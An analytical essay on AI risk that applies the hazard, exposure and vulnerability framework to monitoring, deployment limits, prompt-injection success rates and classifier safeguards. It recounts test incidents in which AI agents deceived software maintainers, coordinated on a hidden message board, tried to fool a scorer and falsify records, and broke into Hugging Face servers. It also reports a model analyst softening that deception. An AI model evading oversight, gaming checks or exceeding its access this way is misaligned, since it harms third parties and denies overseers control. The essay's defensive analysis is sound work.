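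Biology may be a case of the harder kind. In the same month, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of its biology thresholds, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability. His doubt is most justified if the tests score only complete success, because a model could then go from almost always failing to often succeeding between one release and the next. Scoring each step separately would give more warning, but it wouldn't help with dangers that arise by a route the testers left out.

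Past incidents offer limited help in finding such routes. Ziosi and colleagues note that public databases of AI incidents depend largely on voluntary reports, so they may reflect what attracted attention more than what was likely or severe. They classify identifying unprecedented events as a problem where traditional risk management does not fit advanced AI, and the neglect of deployment settings as a failure to apply methods that people already agree on.

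Developers often assess a model early, but many harms appear only after other companies have built it into their products. A model that passes every test alone may behave differently once a company connects it to a customer database, a payment system and a second model, and the developer who ran the tests may never see that combination. The 2021 definition covers this case too, because the hazard comes from combining the parts.

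## Reducing exposure by monitoring or by limiting deployment

A developer who can't be sure of having found every hazard in a model can still limit how many people and systems the model can affect. Keeping houses off a floodplain or evacuating a village below a volcano reduces exposure in the same way. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat monitoring as the way to reduce exposure, but detecting a hazard does not itself put anyone out of its reach. Their own examples of lower exposure, such as the chemical plant far from towns, all limit where something operates or what it can reach, and none involves monitoring.

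### What to count

An analyst can measure exposure to a flood by counting the houses on the floodplain. For an AI system, the analyst can count at least four things: its users, its actions, its permissions, and the other systems it can reach.

A system can be high on one of these counts and low on another. A translation model might have ten million users but only return text, so a fault mostly affects whoever asked for the translation. An agent, meaning a model that carries out a task by itself over many steps, might have a single user and permission to change the software behind a city's traffic lights. Its mistakes could then hurt any driver in the city, although none of them uses it. A model with few permissions can also reach many people, since permission to send email is enough to put everyone with an email address within reach.

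Whether a limit on deployment reduces exposure depends on the hazard. A model that can read a company's files but can't send anything out exposes the company to wrong summaries but not to leaks.

According to its *Incident Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times on a simulated network in July 2026, using seven models. It left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainers. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

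The exposure was close to zero when measured by users or by runs. But those 122 runs could reach a large part of the world through the internet, and the agents targeted people who were not using the models.

### A monitor as a warning system

The detectors that Hendrycks described call in a human reviewer or switch the model to a cautious fallback. They reduce exposure only if their warnings lead to such a response, just as a flood siren protects people only if they hear it and leave.

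The claim that monitoring reduces exposure therefore depends on a chain of four events. The monitor has to notice the hazard, and do so early enough. Somebody, or some automatic control, then has to act on the alert, and the action has to take the people or systems at risk out of the hazard's reach. The share of exposure removed is the product of the four probabilities, each taken on the condition that the earlier steps succeeded:

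Share removed = P(notices) × P(in time) × P(acts) × P(action works)

With probabilities of 90%, 80%, 70% and 90%, monitoring removes about 45% of the exposure, so a developer who quoted only the first figure would overstate the benefit by a factor of two.

Monitoring is hardest when someone is trying to evade it. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* points out that people who misuse a model have a reason to try new methods, since familiar ones are easier to catch, and that they may use machine learning to evade the detector. Anomaly detectors are meant to catch even hazards nobody has listed by flagging anything unusual, but in 2021 detectors for large images still couldn't reliably flag random noise they hadn't seen before.

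In the AISI test, the alert came too late to prevent the harm. The unsanctioned activity took place between 25 and 28 July, and the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers only on the morning of the 28th. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of that alert, but it had come from general security monitoring. AISI had no monitor built to watch the test as it ran. An alert that comes after the harm has begun can still limit the damage, but in the vocabulary of disaster research, it adds to coping capacity and does little to reduce exposure.

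Stopping the agents also did not end all exposure, because shutting down an agent does not remove what it has already released. One agent had left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used this material. AISI had to work with GitHub, where this happened, to remove what remained and notify the users the model had contacted.

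### Too many alerts

That leaves the question of whether anybody acts. Suppose a coding assistant handles 1,000,000 sessions a day, all of which can change critical systems such as hospital software, and 10 of them are hazardous. A monitor catches 90% of the hazardous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

Real alerts = 10 × 0.9 = 9

False alerts = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The staff receive about 1,009 alerts a day, and fewer than 1% of them are real. The monitor wrongly flags only one harmless session in a thousand, but there are about 100,000 harmless sessions for each hazardous one.

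If the staff have time to review 200 alerts, chosen at random, they cover about a fifth of all alerts and, on average, about 1.8 of the 10 hazardous sessions. Even if every review comes in time to stop the harm, exposure falls by 18% rather than 90%.

Raising the monitor's catch rate would hardly help. Even if it caught all 10 hazardous sessions, the staff would still reach only 2 of them, because there would be just as many false alerts. Cutting the false alerts to a tenth would leave 109 alerts in all. The staff could then read every alert and reach all 9 hazardous sessions that the monitor catches.

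Another reason *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* calls for detectors with few false alarms is alarm fatigue, in which people who hear many false alarms start to ignore them. If ten reviewers share the 200 alerts, each of them sees a real case about once in six days. If they get into the habit of dismissing alerts and dismiss half of the real ones, the reduction in exposure drops from 18% to 9%. Hendrycks and Mazeika class alarm fatigue as an operational risk, one that concerns how an organisation runs a system. The same detector could therefore remove most of the exposure at one company and very little at another.

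The 2021 agenda also proposes research on triage, so that a detector could separate trivial anomalies from dangerous ones. If the detector ranked its alerts and the top 200 included 7 of the 9 real ones, exposure would fall by 70% with no extra staff.

The company could instead skip the monitor and remove access to critical systems from half of the sessions. If the hazardous sessions are spread evenly, 5 of the 10 can no longer reach those systems. If the company does both, the monitor covers half as many sessions and produces about 505 alerts, so the same 200 reviews cover 40% of them. The staff still review about 1.8 hazardous sessions, but out of 5 instead of 10.

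| Arrangement | Hazardous sessions still reaching critical systems | Fall in exposure |
|---|---|---|
| No measures | 10 | None |
| Monitor, with 200 alerts reviewed at random | 8.2 | 18% |
| The same, but the monitor catches every hazardous session | 8.0 | 20% |
| The same as the first monitor, but with a tenth of the false alerts | 1.0 | 90% |
| Half the sessions lose access, no monitor | 5.0 | 50% |
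| Half the sessions lose access, plus the first monitor and its reviews | 3.2 | 68% |

The 50% reduction depends on which half loses access. It is a reasonable guess that accidents are spread evenly across the two halves. Attackers, though, will try to keep their access, and if all 10 hazardous sessions belong to attackers who succeed, the limit prevents none of them. A company that checks identities might do better than 50% if most attackers use anonymous accounts and can't pass the check.

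### Limiting where a system runs and what it can touch

Companies that operate self-driving taxis limit them to an operating domain, the stated conditions in which the vehicle is meant to drive safely. For example, a taxi might be allowed to drive only on certain streets, below a certain speed, in daylight and when it isn't snowing. Keeping the taxis in the depot when it snows prevents accidents in snow, even if the engineers don't know what would cause them.

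The limit depends partly on monitoring. If fog comes down during a journey, the taxi has to recognise that it has left its domain and stop somewhere safe. The 2021 agenda discusses a related idea, a model's domain of competence, meaning the set of inputs it can handle. Models could show where that domain ends by expressing uncertainty, but the agenda notes that they are often overconfident.

An operating domain is much harder to write down for a general-purpose model than for a taxi company, which can mark its streets on a map. Nobody has a list of everything people might ask a chatbot, and what the model can do depends on the prompt, the connected tools and the systems further downstream. Ziosi and colleagues explain that a safety analysis normally starts from a system's intended use, and that for frontier AI it also has to cover unintended uses and foreseeable misuse. Most organisations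 do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

Developers can avoid part of this problem by limiting permissions instead of topics. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend the principle of least privilege, under which an agent gets only the permissions and power it needs for its task. An agent that pays invoices has to read them and propose payments to known suppliers. It doesn't need to add suppliers or open the staff's medical records. If it lacks those permissions, a bad goal, an attacker or an unforeseen fault can't make it misuse them. Hendrycks and Mazeika also list separation of duties, under which no agent can control the system alone. In the invoice example, a person or another program would approve each payment.

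Something outside the model has to enforce the limit. AISI had not specifically told its agents to stay off the open internet or avoid deceiving people, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. The instructions might have helped, but AISI concluded that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

Least privilege would have suited this test, since the agents needed the internet only to fetch tools. A connection limited to downloads from approved sites might have been enough. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations and is now building them into its cyber tests. These controls make the tests somewhat less realistic, because a human attacker has the whole internet available and AISI wanted to know what the models could do in the same position.

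Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, put more weight on monitoring. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Martin compared the AISI test with other evaluations that had reached the internet. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta had connected tests to the internet by accident, and AISI had allowed access on purpose. Martin thought the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the agents. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research defended AISI's experiment as reasonable practice but agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

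These tests also lacked a working limit on what the agents could reach, but in every case except AISI's, the testers believed they had one. Martin's argument is strongest here, because a monitor can reveal that a limit has failed, while a developer who relies on the limit alone may not find out. For the same reason, AISI went back after the incident and scanned about 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour it had missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

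### One model with two kinds of access

A third kind of limit is staged access, in which a developer releases a model to a small group of users first and to more users later. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against misuse, to everyone. It limited Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some of those safeguards lifted, to a small group.

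Anthropic kept this arrangement for its November release. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mowshowitz confirms that the two differ only in their safeguards. Both therefore carry the same inherent hazard, but they differ in who can use which of the model's abilities.

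Anthropic limits who can use Mythos, while for Fable it relies on classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests and can have their own weaknesses. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers it. In most applications, this is Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

The switch takes place without anyone having to read an alert, so the shortage of reviewers doesn't matter. At its launch in June, Fable 5 switched models in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Five percent of a million sessions would be 50,000, more than any review team could handle. Anthropic could make the classifiers so cautious partly because a false alarm does the user little harm: an answer from a somewhat weaker model is better than a refusal. False alarms affect biologists and chemists more, because the June version passed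 most requests in their subjects to the weaker model. Anthropic has since reduced false alarms in biology.

For some requests, even a perfect classifier could not tell a defender from an attacker, because both would ask the same question in the same words. Anthropic makes this point about cybersecurity and biology. Its application process can use information that a single request doesn't contain, such as who is asking and what they work on. For these requests, limiting access by user makes more sense than training a better classifier.

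The classifiers still have to detect attacks designed to evade them. In cyber evaluations that involved no attempt at evasion, they stopped Fable 5 from making any progress. In a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws, participants spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round the safeguards. However, AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them on a large scale. To help with this, it keeps customers' data for 30 days, which also lets it look for attacks spread over many requests.

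### How limits widen

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarks on how quickly the June release came, less than three months after Anthropic had judged this level of ability so disruptive that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

Anthropic has since loosened other limits. It designed Fable 5.1 to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5, except that Fable 5.1 allows users to search source code for vulnerabilities. By November it had expanded the programmes through which organisations apply for access to Mythos. In June it had announced that it would keep data from all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, but by November eligible customers could use Fable 5.2 with no data retention while they waited for a system that monitors the data on their own infrastructure.

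Each of these changes has a plausible reason. For example, defenders need to find flaws in their own code, and some customers have strict privacy rules. Anthropic had also said in April that it hoped to release such models generally once its safeguards were strong enough, so the June release followed a plan. But the 2021 agenda warns that competition may push companies to take shortcuts on safety. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a company widened access because its safeguards improved or because its rivals were catching up. It would help if the company published, before each stage, what test results would justify moving to the next.

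A limit can also become too loose without anybody changing it. AISI, which had no product to sell, had judged that giving earlier models open internet access was an acceptable risk. By its own account, it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models became more capable.

Limiting deployment also prevents beneficial uses that monitoring would mostly allow. A company that withholds its best model from everyone outside a small programme also withholds it from the hospital that wants to check its software for flaws. Limits are easiest to justify where a permission greatly extends a system's reach but adds little usefulness, such as unrestricted internet access for an agent that only has to download tools. Where the same access is both useful and dangerous, a developer may do better to grant it and watch closely, provided that the alerts are few enough to read or the response is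 automatic.

But monitoring can lead a company to increase exposure, just as a levee leads people to build houses on a floodplain. Anthropic gives Fable's safeguards as the reason it can offer the model to all users. Suppose that safeguards stop 90% of hazardous sessions, and that a company with 10 such sessions a day responds by opening its model to 20 times as many people, with the same rate of hazardous sessions. Of the 200 hazardous sessions a day, 20 now get through, twice as many as before the company had any safeguards. The benefits may also have grown twentyfold, so the wider release could still be the right decision. But the company would be accepting more risk in return for more benefit, and it would be wrong to describe this as a 90% reduction in risk.

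## Vulnerability of models, of systems and of people

Limits and monitors never prevent all exposure to a hazard, and the damage then depends on how vulnerable the exposed person or thing is. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that robustness reduces vulnerability, but they don't specify whose. In their wet-floor footnote, vulnerability is the frailty of the person who might fall, while in the robustness pillar it is a model's tendency to make mistakes when its input is unusual or adversarial. None of the remedies for vulnerability in their everyday examples, such as the seatbelt, makes a machine less likely to make mistakes.

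When a company deploys a model, at least three things can be vulnerable: the model, the product built on it, and the people the product affects. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) separates the model from the product. Burton's "ML system" includes the trained model and the steps that process its output, such as a plausibility check, a second calculation, or a rule that discards the output when the input looks unfamiliar. A model's error becomes a safety failure only if these steps don't compensate for it and the system can then do something unsafe. For example, a car might miss a pedestrian in one camera image and find them in the next, so Burton wants engineers to specify how many misses in a row the car can tolerate.

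### Triage in an emergency department

Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort arriving patients into urgent and non-urgent cases based on their intake notes. The model sometimes makes mistakes when the typing is garbled or the symptoms are unusual. Out of 1,000 urgent patients with such notes, it misclassifies 100 as non-urgent, 50 for each reason. A nurse who reviews the list catches all 50 errors caused by garbled typing but only 10 of those caused by unusual symptoms. The other 40 patients wait too long, and a fifth of them, or 8 people, suffer lasting harm.

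The hospital, or somebody else, could make any one of these changes:

| Change | Urgent patients the model misses | Patients who wait too long | Patients harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40 | 8 |
| The model learns to read garbled notes | 50 | 40 | 8 |
| The model misses half as many unusual cases | 75 | 20 | 4 |
| A second nurse catches half of the cases the first one misses | 100 | 20 | 4 |
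| Better treatment of chronic illness halves the chance that a delay causes lasting harm | 100 | 40 | 4 |

Teaching the model to read garbled notes halves its error rate but protects no patients, because the nurse was already catching those errors. Improving it on unusual symptoms removes only a quarter of the errors, but these include many that the nurse would miss. Adding the second nurse makes the product less vulnerable without changing the model. Better treatment of chronic illness makes the patients less vulnerable without changing the model or the product.

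If the hospital shares the model with a second hospital that has older patients, and 40% of delayed patients there suffer lasting harm, the number of patients lastingly harmed would be 16 instead of 8. The model's score on a robustness benchmark would be the same at both hospitals.

Improving the model can even make the product worse. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* warns that people who can't tell when to override a model may defer to it too much. Once the model can read garbled notes, the nurse may see far fewer errors and so check less carefully. If the nurse then catches only 5 of the unusual cases, 45 patients will wait too long and 9 will suffer lasting harm.

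### Fragility curves

The triage example treats each vulnerability as a single percentage, but whether something breaks also depends on how hard it is hit. Earthquake engineers describe this with a fragility curve, which gives the probability that a building suffers at least a stated level of damage at each intensity of shaking. They often use this form:

P(damage at intensity x) = Φ(ln(x/θ) / β)

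Here θ is the intensity at which half of such buildings would suffer the damage, and β sets how gradually the probability rises. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result into a probability. Engineers often measure intensity by the ground's peak acceleration, as a fraction of g, the acceleration due to gravity. With β at 0.5, two imaginary buildings would have these chances of collapse:

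| Peak ground acceleration | Old building (θ = 0.4 g) | Strengthened building (θ = 0.8 g) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 g | 0.3% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.2 g | 8% | 0.3% |
| 0.4 g | 50% | 8% |
| 0.8 g | 92% | 50% |

The damage curve in UNDRO's 1979 report gave the average share of value lost, whereas a fragility curve gives the chance of one particular outcome. Cracked walls and collapse would therefore need separate fragility curves. A fragility curve describes only the building. How often the ground shakes is part of the hazard, and how many people are inside is part of the exposure.

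Engineers can describe a model's vulnerability by its failure rate at each level of difficulty. For instance, they could test a driving model in increasingly thick fog and plot its errors against visibility in metres. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* asks researchers to stress-test systems and find their "breaking points", but it also recommends concentrating on "wild" shifts in the data, which cause large drops in accuracy. If researchers measure the size of a shift by the drop it causes, they can't tell whether the model is fragile or the test is hard. The Mercalli earthquake scale has a similar drawback because it grades shaking partly by the damage to buildings. Measuring fog by visibility avoids this problem, but there is no agreed unit for how unusual a request to a chatbot is.

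Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers do have a numerical scale, because they usually limit how much an attacker may change each picture. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* warns against relying too heavily on this limit. Somebody trying to get a film past a copyright detector has no reason to keep the change small, and can rotate the image or distort it visibly.

Safety engineers often use a single failure rate instead of a curve. Burton defines it as:

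Failure rate = Inputs where the system breaks its guarantees / All inputs that meet the stated assumptions

This figure combines the system's vulnerability with how often difficult conditions occur. A driving model that fails on 1% of clear scenes and 20% of foggy ones has an overall failure rate of about 2% where 5% of scenes are foggy and 6.7% where 30% are, even though it is equally robust in both places. Burton acknowledges that nobody can fully describe the mix of conditions a self-driving car will meet, so any measured rate only approximates the real one.

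### How often hostile instructions succeed

For attacks on language models, testers can plot failures against the number of attempts. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something, such as an email, that an agent will read while working for a user. If the agent obeys, it might forward the user's private messages to the attacker.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives success rates on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. For an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark that went up to 100 attempts. The table shows the chance that at least one attempt succeeds:

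| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | Not given |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier benchmark) | 4.7% | 33.6% | Not given | 63% |

On the 2026 benchmark, the most robust model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed within 15 attack attempts 9.2% of the time, and most of the others failed between 24% and 53% of the time.

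If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

1 − (1 − 0.047)^k

That comes to 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. The measured success rate after 100 attempts was 63%, probably because the model is much easier to attack in some situations than in others.

The low rates for Fable 5.1 are based on only 5 successful attacks in 7,124 trials. At that rate, an attacker would have about a 7% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. The Opus 4.5 results suggest that this estimate could be too high. It could also be far too low, because the benchmark uses a fixed collection of attacks and a real attacker can adapt to a model's weaknesses.

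Gray Swan also tested the models with an automated attacker that it had trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. Given 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios, the attacker succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 against Fable 5.1 and in 27 against Opus 5. Its success rate per attempt was 9.3% against Fable 5.1 and 2.7% against Opus 5. Fable 5.1 was less robust than Opus 5 in this test, although it is more robust on the fixed benchmark, which covers more than coding. These figures count attempts without measuring how strong each one was. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact target, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

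### The same model in different products

Some of the benchmark figures measure the performance of more than the model they name. Fable's classifiers sent 23% of the Fable 5.1 trials to the older Opus 4.8, so the test measured a combination of models and classifiers. This probably made little difference to the result, because the success rates were about the same whichever model answered.

In the coding test, Anthropic also added probes, which inspect material for hidden instructions before the model acts on it. The automated attacker's success rate per attempt against Fable 5.1 fell by more than three quarters, from 9.3% to 2.1%. The number of scenarios in which it eventually succeeded fell less, from 31 to 18. The probes therefore help more against an attacker with one attempt than against one with 200.

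Anthropic had earlier tested safeguards for agents that use a web browser. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with no safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. For Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 13.8%, 10.8% and 1.9%. Sonnet 4.5 was more vulnerable as a model, but the system that combined it with the improved safeguards was less vulnerable than Opus 4.5 with the old ones.

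The kind of work an agent does can matter even more. VentureBeat reports that 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed, even without extra safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of a breach by the 200th attempt was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. A buyer could not have inferred this risk from the coding result alone.

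Vulnerability also depends on the hazard. A building that withstands earthquakes may still burn easily. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. But in tests without the safeguards that Anthropic adds in its products, it refused malicious requests from its users less often than the other models compared.

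None of these rates measures how vulnerable the affected people are. If an agent forwards a month of messages to an attacker, the leak may reveal one user's shopping lists but expose a journalist's source. The journalist could reduce the damage by keeping sources' names out of the mailbox, which would not change the agent's success rate on any benchmark.

### Whether a model's error is itself a hazard

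The 2021 agenda's stop-sign example raises an objection to classing robustness as a way to reduce vulnerability. For a pedestrian, a car that drives through stop signs is a hazard. Training the model to read unusual signs makes such cars rarer, so it reduces the hazard to the pedestrian.

The reply is that hazard, exposure and vulnerability depend on where the analyst draws the boundary around whatever is at risk. Suppose a fleet of cars meets 10,000 strange stop signs a day. The model misreads 2% of them, other systems in the car fail to catch 10% of those errors, somebody is crossing in 5% of the remaining cases, and 30% of the resulting collisions cause serious injury:

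Serious injuries = Strange signs × P(misread) × P(not caught) × P(someone crossing) × P(serious injury)

This gives 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.3, or 0.3 serious injuries a day. The boundary determines which factor each number belongs to, but it doesn't change the total.

| What is at risk | Hazard | Its vulnerability | What a more robust model reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Strange signs | Chance of misreading a sign (2%) | Vulnerability |
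| The car | Strange signs | Chance of driving through (0.2%) | Vulnerability |
| The pedestrian | Cars that drive through stop signs (20 a day) | Chance that a collision causes serious injury (30%) | Hazard |

The reply is sound, and it fits Burton's account, in which an error in one part of a system can cause a failure further along. But it weakens the claim that each pillar has its own factor. Hendrycks and Mazeika match robustness to vulnerability by treating the model as the thing at risk. They write that anomaly detection, a form of monitoring, reduces an operator's exposure. Alignment reduces hazards that the model poses to other people. The three pillars get different factors partly because the thing at risk changes from one pillar to the next.

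If the analyst treats the pedestrian as the one at risk throughout, robustness and alignment both reduce the hazard, because both make dangerous cars rarer. If the analyst treats the model as the thing at risk throughout, robustness reduces vulnerability, but alignment does not clearly fit any of the three factors, because a model's bad goal is not an external hazard.

Hendrycks and Mazeika could answer by drawing one boundary around the model, the car and everybody on the road. A strange sign is then a hazard from outside, and robustness makes the whole system less vulnerable to it. A model with a bad goal is a hazard inside the boundary, like the chemical inside the plant, and alignment reduces that hazard. Robustness and alignment still act on separate factors in the risk equation, but they do so for different hazards, so the pillars no longer divide up the equation "for a given hazard".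 "Vulnerability" also comes to include the model's misreadings, the car's failed checks and the pedestrian's frailty, and research on robustness addresses only the misreadings.

An analyst who changes the boundary partway through a calculation can count the same improvement twice. If a better model misreads 1% of strange signs instead of 2%, serious injuries fall from 0.3 to 0.15 a day. An analyst who halves the hazard because fewer cars drive through, and then halves the vulnerability because the model is more robust, will wrongly get 0.075. Taking the pedestrian's point of view throughout avoids this mistake and shows that the chance of serious injury in a collision is still 30%.

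## When one model is hazard, exposed element and safeguard

In a chemical plant, the hazard may be a toxin, the exposed element a worker and the safeguard a protective suit. An engineer can lower the hazard by switching to a milder chemical, and the suit still works as well as it did before. An AI model can be all three. A coding assistant might delete a customer's records, which makes it a hazard. It might obey an instruction that an attacker has hidden in an email, which makes it an exposed element. The company using it may also have it check changes made by other programs before they go live, which makes it a safeguard. If the company replaces the assistant with a more capable model, it changes the hazard, the exposed element and the safeguard at the same time.

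We can decide whether a misread stop sign counts as a hazard or a vulnerability by drawing one boundary around whatever is at risk and keeping to it. But this doesn't separate the roles of hazard, exposed element and safeguard here, because copies of the same model can be on both sides of the boundary.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. One was an internal research model that it had trained to be persistent and did not plan to release. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already publicly available. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. Some tasks seem to be impossible. According to OpenAI's August technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed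 with one another came from this group.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did up to 13 July. METR is an independent evaluator. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI's account is the main source for later events.

Agents in training had been leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages since May, before the July test. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents' activity disabled the store on 4 July, and OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the cyber tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed and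 failed to act on several warnings.

On 8 July agents set up a new message board. By 13 July about 1,200 of them had used it, sending over 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out what the flags were, but they believed a model would read the record of their actions and disqualify anyone who had cheated. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could simply have handed in the flags. Instead they looked for ways to fool the scorer or falsify the records.

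This search led them to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, where they hoped to find clues about the scorer. About 700 agents joined the attack. They ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were. On 19 July agents got further into OpenAI's own research systems. This triggered an alert, and OpenAI stopped the tests in response. A day later, OpenAI connected the tests with the attack on Hugging Face.

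| Stage | Hazard | Exposed elements | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to 7 July | Agents misusing the package store | The store; agents that read the notes | Monitoring tool; on-call staff |
| 8–10 July | Agents trying to cheat | The scorer; records of the agents' actions; agents that read the board | Isolation of the agents from one another; the rules of the task |
| 11–13 July | About 700 attacking agents | Hugging Face and the owners of its private data | Hugging Face's AI-assisted detection; refusals by a few agents |
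| 19–20 July | Agents with administrator access | OpenAI's research systems, including credentials for its monitoring tool | The same monitoring tool; staff who stopped the tests |
| Investigation | Misleading analysis by a model | The investigators' conclusions | GPT-5.6 Sol as analyst; METR's manual checks |

### Where the labels become ambiguous

OpenAI lists the messages that led other agents away from their goals among the causes of the incident, so an agent that found the message board was at first an exposed element. It often became part of the hazard within hours. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, over 90% quickly joined in. One reasoned that its task was impossible and added, "peers doing it. We should continue."

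Some agents were hazards and safeguards at once. One asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and another vetoed the email because it would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). The first agent obeyed. METR thinks the vetoing agent probably took part in the attack anyway. Another agent recognised the attack as malicious and did not join in. But the agents achieved very little as safeguards. METR found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

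It is also unclear whether the event that did most to wind down the attack counts as a safeguard. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. METR suspects that some outside process killed them but does not know why. If nobody meant to stop the attack, the agents stopped by luck rather than because of a safeguard.

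GPT-5.6 Sol filled all three roles. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it, and the rest ran on the research model. METR then used Sol to analyse the incident, because people did not have time to read the roughly 1,300 long transcripts. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. When METR asked for a second review, another copy of Sol suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, partly because other agents had approved the change.

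METR found no sign that Sol had lied in its analysis, but could not rule it out. METR also worried that reading about agents working together might make Sol more inclined to collude with them. Sol was thus exposed to the material it was assessing, and its errors could have misled the people relying on it.

An analyst can keep the labels usable by attaching them to events instead of models. When agent A reads a message and changes its goal, the message is the hazard and agent A is the exposed element. When agent A attacks a server, agent A is the hazard and the server is the exposed element. This works for describing what happened but helps less in choosing a remedy, since retraining the model would affect both events.

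### Risk as a function of capability

Let c stand for how capable a model is. If every factor depends on it, the risk equation becomes:

Risk(c) = Hazard(c) × Exposure(c) × Vulnerability(c)

Each factor can move either way as c rises:

| Factor | How more capability can raise it | How more capability can lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The model does more damage when it pursues a wrong goal | It makes fewer mistakes through incompetence |
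| Exposure | Companies give it more users and permissions, and it gets past limits by itself | A better monitor catches more hazards in time |
| Vulnerability | Attackers use it to find weaknesses | Defenders use it to repair weaknesses, and it resists hostile instructions better |

For small changes, the growth rates add up:

(1/R) dR/dc = (1/H) dH/dc + (1/E) dE/dc + (1/V) dV/dc

When greater capability raises the hazard and widens exposure, risk falls only if vulnerability drops enough to outweigh both. Suppose a new model raises the hazard by 30% and exposure by 50%, and better safeguards cut vulnerability by 40%. Risk is then 1.3 × 1.5 × 0.6 = 1.17 times what it was. A company that tested only the safeguards would report a 40% improvement when risk had risen by 17%. With the same model and safeguards, risk would fall if the company kept the growth in exposure below 28%.

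Nobody has measured these growth rates for a real model, but the July incident gives some evidence of their direction. OpenAI found that the longer it let agents reason, the more likely they were to use the message board. Unlike a tank of chlorine, which cannot move itself closer to a town, the agents also widened the exposure themselves. They reached the internet even though OpenAI had given them no direct access to it.

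On the defending side, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that language models distinguished the attack from the daily noise in security data. Other models then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task the company would have expected to take days.

A more capable model can be hazardous as soon as somebody runs it, but it improves the safeguards only if somebody uses it as one. OpenAI had long used models to monitor the written reasoning of its other models, mostly when those models were helping its staff with coding. It has since extended this monitoring to tests, and says the current monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

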